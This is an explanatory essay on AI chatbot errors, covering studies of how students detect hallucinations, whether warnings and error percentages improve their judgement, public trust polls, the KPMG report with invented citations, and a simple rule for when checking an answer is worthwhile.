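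In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefits of good explanations outweigh the harm of bad ones. They randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

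If that result held generally, even a chatbot that was usually right could do novices more harm than good. But laypeople in the Columbia experiment did benefit from correct explanations. Both experiments measured how well people answered while they could see an explanation, so they are better evidence about immediate decisions than about what students remember a month later.

### How students say they spot errors

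In Duke University's survey, 75% of students agreed that AI gives inaccurate answers, and 94% believed that its accuracy varies by area of study. Duke gives no sample size or date with these results. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, because students could agree whether they saw one mistake a year or one a day.

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 what hallucinations they had seen, how they had identified them and why they thought hallucinations happened. The most common complaint was incorrect or non-existent sources, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems. One student had received Arduino code that looked correct but did not work.

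Of 96 useful comments about detection, 54% described a judgement about the answer itself, for example that it was illogical, too long or too general. The other 46% described verifying the answer. Most of these involved comparing it with another source, such as lecture slides, or running the code, but 30% of them involved going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Only about a third of all the comments therefore described a check that didn't rely on the model.

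Students can easily reject an illogical answer, but they need another source to check a plausible one. Some sensibly treated a lack of citations as a warning sign, although the most common complaint shows that an answer with citations can still be unreliable. The survey covers only errors that students noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

Many of the students thought the model searched a database and made something up when it found nothing. Others blamed unclear prompts. A vague question can produce a bad answer, but students who believe that good prompts prevent hallucinations may stop checking the answers when they have written a prompt carefully.

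*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom system that planted plausible errors in chatbots that children were building. If another model rated a child's instructions as unclear, too vague or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it false but fluent. It stopped planting errors once the instructions improved. This lets researchers study how children react to believable mistakes, but a child could reasonably conclude that clear instructions make a chatbot truthful.

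### What changed after a lesson on hallucinations

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied whether learning about hallucinations changes how students search for information. They taught a two-and-a-half-hour lesson to high-school students on a summer course in June 2025, and 19 of the students took part in the study. All 19 already agreed that language models can produce inaccurate information, but eight used a chatbot's answers to questions about current events without checking them.

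The lesson covered why models lack recent information, why they invent references and how to verify what they produce. Before and after the lesson, students answered questions about current events and found ten links to support one side of a debate. They could use any tool, including a provided chatbot that often lacked the information needed for the current events questions.

Students improved a lot on current events. They went straight to the provided chatbot for 42% of the questions before the lesson and 16% afterwards. Ten students had perfect scores both times, and eight of the other nine got one after the lesson. But the second test had only two questions, and there was no control group. The class had also gone over the answers to the first test, so students knew when the chatbot had misled them. One explained the switch to Google by writing, "Last time, LLM lied to me". Seeing their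 own mistakes may have changed students' behaviour more than the explanation of how models work.

The lesson made less difference to the search for links. The number of students who submitted at least one non-existent source fell from seven to four. Three of those four had checked their answers about current events, so they knew how to verify information but didn't do it consistently. Li and colleagues suggest that effort was one reason, since opening ten links is more tedious than looking up one fact. The students had also received no immediate feedback on their first set of links.

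The wording of the chatbot's answers also affected whether students checked them. Students checked 3 of the 16 times it simply stated an answer to a question about current events, and 6 of the 10 times it mentioned a gap in its knowledge or recommended checking. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning about a particular answer may do more to get students to check than general knowledge that models make mistakes.

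### Judging a warning by two scores

A student who rejects everything a chatbot writes avoids its wrong answers but gets no help from its correct ones. Evaluating a warning about AI errors therefore requires measuring both the share of wrong answers that students reject and the share of correct answers that they accept.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three classes decide which to accept. The first class has had no warning, the second has heard that "AI is wrong 60% of the time", and the third has had a lesson on the kinds of question this chatbot gets wrong.

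| Invented example | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5 of 20 (25%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 81 |
| Frightening percentage | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 60 |
| Lesson on likely errors | 12 of 20 (60%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 84 |

The frightening percentage and the lesson worked equally well by the first score, but by the second score, the class given the percentage also rejected 32 right answers, compared with 8 for the class given the lesson.

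The class with no warning accepted 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The frightened class accepted 60% and 40%, which is the same gap, so the warning made students more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The lesson widened the gap to 50 points. In psychology, signal detection theory similarly separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say yes.

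The value of a warning also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong answers that students reject and *a* the share of right answers that they accept. Then:

share of correct decisions = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

The frightening percentage raised *r* and lowered *a* by 35 points each, so it would help only if more than half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, a warning would have to raise *r* by more than 19 points for every point it lowered *a*.

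This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. A nursing teacher might consider accepting a wrong drug dose 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one. With that weight, a warning that raised *r* by as much as it lowered *a* would be slightly worthwhile even at an error rate of 5%. Rejecting a right answer also does little harm if the student then looks it up and finds it was correct.

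### Studies that measured both scores

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both scores in 36 Estonian students in their final year of high school. Nineteen of them read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight math puzzles, each with an answer recommended by ChatGPT, and chose whether to use it. Half of the recommended answers were wrong.

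| Score | General introduction | Text on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Correct decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |

*The figures follow from the published rates of accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones.*

The small increase in the first score could be due to chance, but the fall in the second was statistically significant. If we take both changes at face value, the text would improve students' decisions only if more than about 71% of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong.

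The second score is hard to interpret, however, because students who declined a recommendation went on to solve the puzzle themselves. Some may have declined because they wanted to work it out, which many teachers would welcome. Students also rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. The result is a reason to measure both scores in other classrooms, but the study had too few participants to prove that such texts backfire. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

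Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models fail, and pupils practised judging prompts and responses. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

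Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt, and they scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). This is closer to what a teacher would want, because they accepted fewer weak prompts without clearly rejecting more good ones.

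The workshop's advantage is still uncertain. The workshop group scored higher on a combined measure of how well pupils distinguished good prompts from weak ones, but not significantly so. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes to the groups rather than individual pupils, so the groups may have differed from the start. The two acceptance rates measure how pupils judged prompts, which is a different skill from finding a false date in an answer.

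Other studies show how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones without a warning. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers agreed with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right (97%) and differed from it in only 4 of the 13 where it was wrong (31%). *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. A general warning to trust the chatbot less might have done little to help these students.

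### General warnings and percentages

The short warning under a chatbot's answers that it can make mistakes seems to have very little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, showed 186 medical students ambiguous cases, followed by advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnoses. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. They were already reluctant to take the advice, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the advice they rejected was correct.

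Telling people to be sceptical may not help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked people to classify images using advice that became less accurate during the experiment. An instruction to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did not improve performance, and tended to worsen it, according to Paderborn University, where both researchers work. Participants trusted the advice less as it deteriorated, even without the instruction, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved again.

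Percentages have had more effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 university students a simulated medical task. They told one group the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasizing errors did more to stop students following incorrect suggestions. In a later experiment, students given a general warning still made more errors with the AI's help than students who worked without it.

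That result supports using percentages, but the conditions were favourable. The figure described the same AI that the students were about to use, and they could easily do the task without help, because they only had to judge which of two colours was more common in an image. A pupil who hears a figure from a test of news citations and then asks for help with algebra has neither advantage. The main findings also concern incorrect suggestions, so they are more relevant to the first score than the second.

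For *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen surveyed 43 students at a British business school and told some of them that only 20% of their classmates had detected hallucinations in a piece of coursework. The paper concludes that this made students less confident about detecting errors, but its table gives those students a much higher confidence score than the others. Elsewhere, the paper states that 20% of students had failed to detect the hallucinations, which would mean that most had succeeded. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the study can't show whether the figure raised or lowered students' confidence.

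No study described here reports both scores for school pupils who were given a frightening headline percentage. Such a figure could plausibly make them reject more right answers, but the closest evidence is the Estonian experiment, which tested an explanatory text. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on several kinds of AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. So "check the references and any recent figures" is probably better advice for a teacher to give than "AI is wrong half the time".

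### Measuring an error rate in class

Bowling's exercise shows pupils mistakes on subjects they know, which gives them a good reason to be careful on subjects they don't. With a few changes, it could also produce an error rate and both scores:

1. Each pupil chooses a subject they know well and writes 20 questions, half of them basic and half obscure. They write down the answers from a reliable source before opening the chatbot.
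2. They ask each question once, in a new chat, and record the model, the date and whether it searched the web.
3. A classmate who doesn't know the subject decides whether to accept or reject each answer.
4. The first pupil marks the answers as right, wrong or declined, using the prepared key.
5. The class calculates the overall error rate, the error rate when answering, and the shares of wrong answers rejected and right answers accepted.

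Writing the questions first stops pupils from keeping only the ones that produced funny mistakes. Mixing basic and obscure questions shows them how much an error rate depends on what they ask. Swapping answers with a classmate lets each pupil judge answers as a learner would, then check the classmate's decisions against their own knowledge of the subject.

One pupil's result will be very imprecise. If 3 of 20 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 15%, but the true rate for questions of that kind could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%. If none of the 20 is wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be up to about 14%. So if one pupil finds two errors about football and another finds five about jazz, this does not show that the chatbot is more accurate about football.

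If 25 pupils ask 20 questions each and 75 of the 500 combined answers are wrong, the rate is still 15%, but the plausible range narrows to about 12% to 18%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because errors tend to cluster in particular subjects. Combining results matters even more for the two scores, because a classmate who sees only three wrong answers can reject none, a third, two thirds or all of them, while the whole class has 75 to judge.

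A larger sample doesn't make the questions more typical. Pupils who enjoy catching the chatbot out will write harder questions than they would ask for homework, and some of their answer keys will contain mistakes. The class could accurately report that "this chatbot, without web search, got 75 of our 500 questions wrong in January 2027", and add how many of the errors were on basic questions. A comparison with a newer model will be fairer if next year's class reuses the same 500 questions, after checking that the answers haven't changed.

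## What error claims do to public trust

Adults judge AI by their own experience and by what they hear about it, since few will ever measure a chatbot's error rate. Most tell pollsters that they doubt its accuracy, but they are also using it more.

### What adults believe and what they do

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults in March 2026 how much of the time they could trust "the information generated by AI". 3% chose "almost all of the time" and 18% "most of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Trust had barely changed since April 2025, when 22% chose one of the top two answers, but the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). At least 30% of adults (51 − 21) must therefore have used AI for research without thinking they could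 trust it most of the time.

Poll results on trust in AI vary with the wording of the question. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. Someone can think AI is right most of the time without being "very confident" in it, so this result doesn't mean trust had halved since Quinnipiac's poll. AP-NORC (2026) reported that confidence had improved somewhat since 2024.

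Americans' general opinions of AI have become less favourable, but this may have little to do with hallucinations, because those opinions cover much more than accuracy. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and 79% expect it to reduce the number of jobs. But the share who think AI gives worse medical advice than people has fallen by five points since 2023.

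Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a Gallup survey that asked about accuracy. The question, published in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, had five answers, from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". People who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days split almost evenly between trust, distrust and neither.

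The two largest surveys are international. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports research by the University of Melbourne, partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveys people about news. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low, according to latest research* gives the institute's 2026 sample as almost 100,000 people.

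| Survey | Dates and sample | Stated trust | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026, 1,397 US adults | 21% trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 51% have used AI to research a topic |
| AP-NORC | July and August 2026, 1,036 US adults | 9% are extremely or very confident in it, 49% not very or not at all | 11% use chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024 |
| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025, more than 5,500 US adults | 33% of recent health users trust its accuracy, 34% distrust it | 25% have used AI for health information |
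| Reuters Institute | 2026, almost 100,000 people in 48 markets | 20% trust news from chatbots | 10% use chatbots for news each week |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries | 54% are wary about trusting AI | 66% use AI regularly |

### Why use grows while stated trust stays low

Part of the explanation is that the people who distrust AI are often not the people who use it. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Press Gazette gives the share who use chatbots for news each week as 10%. If those are the users, the average should be:

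0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

This matches the published figure, so the 20% mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get news from chatbots. People who already trusted chatbots were probably more likely to start using them, so the figures don't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. Trust and use are also correlated across countries. Both are low in Britain, where 6% trust chatbots' answers and 4% use them for news.

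People may also distrust AI for reasons other than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more sceptical about AI's safety, security and effect on society than about its technical ability. Someone who is wary of AI because of privacy can still use it to draft a letter without contradiction. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI in general, so the 54% is not the share who doubt what chatbots tell them.

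People are also selective about what they ask chatbots. In an earlier poll by KFF, a US health research organization, about six in ten adults lacked confidence in chatbots' health information, but larger shares trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, only 7% of Americans relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount (Semafor, *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds*, 2026).

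People may not trust the alternatives to chatbots much either. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, and AP-NORC found that 16% of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care. A person who doubts a chatbot may still find it quicker than another source they doubt.

People have little choice about some of their AI use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found, in *Americans and AI 2026*, that 60% read the AI summaries above search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of the employees they surveyed felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

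### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, and reliance is whether they follow its advice. In Gallup's health survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted AI's accuracy, but 14% reported that its advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. (The accompanying estimate of 14 million adults looks too high, because a quarter of roughly 270 million adults had used AI for health information, and 14% of that group is about 9 million.) More users consulted AI alongside a doctor, with 59% using it for research before a visit and 56% after one.

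It can be hard to tell from people's stated preferences whether they trust AI. Quinnipiac University asked people whose reading of a medical scan they would want if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate than a human. 81% chose both, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, interpreted this as distrust. But a patient who accepted that the AI was more accurate could still want a doctor to catch some of its errors. A better test of reliance would be whose reading the patient followed when the two disagreed.

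In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, students followed fewer incorrect suggestions from an AI when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right. This suggests that the wording of an accuracy figure, as well as its size, can change how much people rely on AI.

Seeing a system fail can lower people's trust in it for a long time. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau, trust did not fully recover when bad advice improved. If chatbots have the same effect, someone who caught one inventing references in 2023 may still distrust its much better successors. People can also come to rely on a system less, as the high-school students taught by Li and colleagues did, although their lesson on hallucinations may also have contributed.

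Expressions of uncertainty may help people decide which answers to check. The same students checked more often when the chatbot's answer included a warning, though the numbers were small. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is less informative because it appears under both right and wrong answers. In 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?* described the effect of such notices on public trust as unknown. The trial by Kıyak and colleagues has since found almost no effect on reliance among medical students.

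Trust can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Shao, who wrote that essay, cites an experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people judged information from ChatGPT more credible when it took the form of a conversation.

### The KPMG report

Many people learn about AI errors from embarrassing incidents rather than from tests. In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies around the world used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to serve their customers. KPMG withdrew the report the following June. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* that four organizations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, had told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

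GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, had identified the errors. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, its investigators assess all 45 of the report's references. Five were accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to a real source but had an altered title or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. Where the investigators found a likely source, they also judged whether it supported KPMG's claim:

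| References | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Untraceable | 12 | – | – | – |

*The breakdown comes from matching the investigators' two lists of verdicts.*

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, so checking them required reading the sources as well as confirming that they existed. KPMG said that the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the 2019 press release it cited does not mention AI. The article it cited about the telecoms company KPN referred to human agents, not AI agents.

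GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the report's references or claims. That is plausible, because many of the errors were easy to find. At five minutes each, checking all 45 references would have taken less than four hours. The report stayed online for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated its claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations".

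The evidence that AI caused the errors is strong but indirect. GPTZero points to a consistent pattern that is unusual in human work, such as reworded titles and articles credited to the companies they describe. GPTZero has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a tool for finding such citations. The objections from UBS and the others don't depend on that tool, but they show only that the claims were wrong, not how KPMG came to make them.

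The incident shows that checking failed, but it doesn't provide an error rate for AI. GPTZero found the report through an automated search for documents with hallucinated citations, so it was bound to find bad ones. If such a search turned up ten reports, they could be ten out of 20 written with AI or ten out of 20,000. The counts within this report don't provide a rate either, because the public doesn't know which tool KPMG's staff used, what they asked it to do or how many errors they removed. Even the share of hallucinated references depends on the definition, from 36% under the strict one GPTZero applied to KPMG to 62% if every altered reference counts.

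### When to check an answer

Calibrated trust means relying on a system to the extent that its reliability on the task at hand justifies. A user can apply this idea by comparing the risk of an error with the effort of checking. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *K* the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when:

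*p* × *C* > *K*

The average loss from not checking a chatbot's answer depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm an error does. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time about both recipes and medicine doses. A bad recipe wastes £10 of food. A wrong dose may do nothing or may put someone in hospital, and the user values the average harm at £5,000. Checking either answer takes a few minutes, which the user values at £1.

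| Invented example | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Average loss without checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2% | £10 | £0.20 | £1 | No |
| Medicine dose | 2% | £5,000 | £100 | £1 | Yes |

Both rows have the same error rate but lead to opposite decisions. Dividing *K* by *C* gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile, which is 10% for the recipe and 0.02% for the dose. Halving the model's error rate would change neither decision. It would have to fall to a hundredth of its present level before the patient could reasonably skip the leaflet in the box, whereas the cook could tolerate five times as many errors. An error rate alone can't settle whether to trust AI, because it leaves out the effort of checking and the harm an error would do.

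The user rarely needs to know *p* exactly. Any rate above 0.02% justifies checking the dose, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's error rate on doses is that low. A rough estimate is enough for the recipe too, unless the cook is asking whether the dish is safe for a guest with a nut allergy, in which case *C* is much higher.

Most checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share *s* of them prevents an average loss of *s* × *p* × *C*. Suppose reading the leaflet would catch 95% of wrong doses and asking a second chatbot would catch half. Reading the leaflet would then prevent an average loss of £95, and asking the second chatbot £50, so the patient should read the leaflet if both take the same time.

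Sometimes the best choice is not to use AI at all. Axios points out that double-checking AI's output can take up the time it saves. If a chatbot saves an analyst three hours on a report but checking its claims takes four, she would be better off writing the report herself, unless errors would matter so little that she could leave some claims unchecked.

### Frightened away or made careless

One worry is that error statistics drive people away from useful tools. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who didn't use chatbots about five possible reasons, of which they could choose several, and 45% gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major one. Since non-users were 51% of the sample, that is about 23% of all adults. More non-users cited lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%). The researchers did not ask where the distrust came from, so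 it could reflect news reports, bad experiences or a general dislike of AI.

Avoiding AI can do harm. Among recent users in Gallup's health survey, 16% had turned to AI because they could not get access to a provider, and a frightening headline might leave such people with no information at all. People who avoid chatbots may also turn to a worse source, since search engines did worse than chatbots in the test of foreign propaganda by NewsGuard and NPR. But alarming claims have not stopped AI from spreading. In an SSRS poll for KFF in early 2026, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, even though KFF found little trust in it, especially among non-users. Use might have grown faster without the alarming claims, but nobody has measured that.

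The opposite worry is that talk of progress makes people careless. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two thirds of employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes at work because of AI. These are shares of people, not tasks, so someone who skipped one check could count the same as someone who never checks. The survey ended in January 2025, before the large improvements of the following two years, so praise for the latest models can't be the cause. Time pressure and convenience are more likely explanations, though good news about accuracy could still make the problem worse.

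The two worries mostly concern different people, but the same headlines reach both groups. WIRED's "wrong about half the time" gives non-users another reason to stay away, while daily users whose experience contradicts it may ignore it. An announcement of "52.5% fewer" errors may encourage people who already check too little. Advice about a particular task avoids much of this problem. "Look up the tax limits on the government's website, because chatbots often leave them out" warns readers about a likely error and makes it easier to check, without discouraging them from using chatbots for other things, such as recipes.
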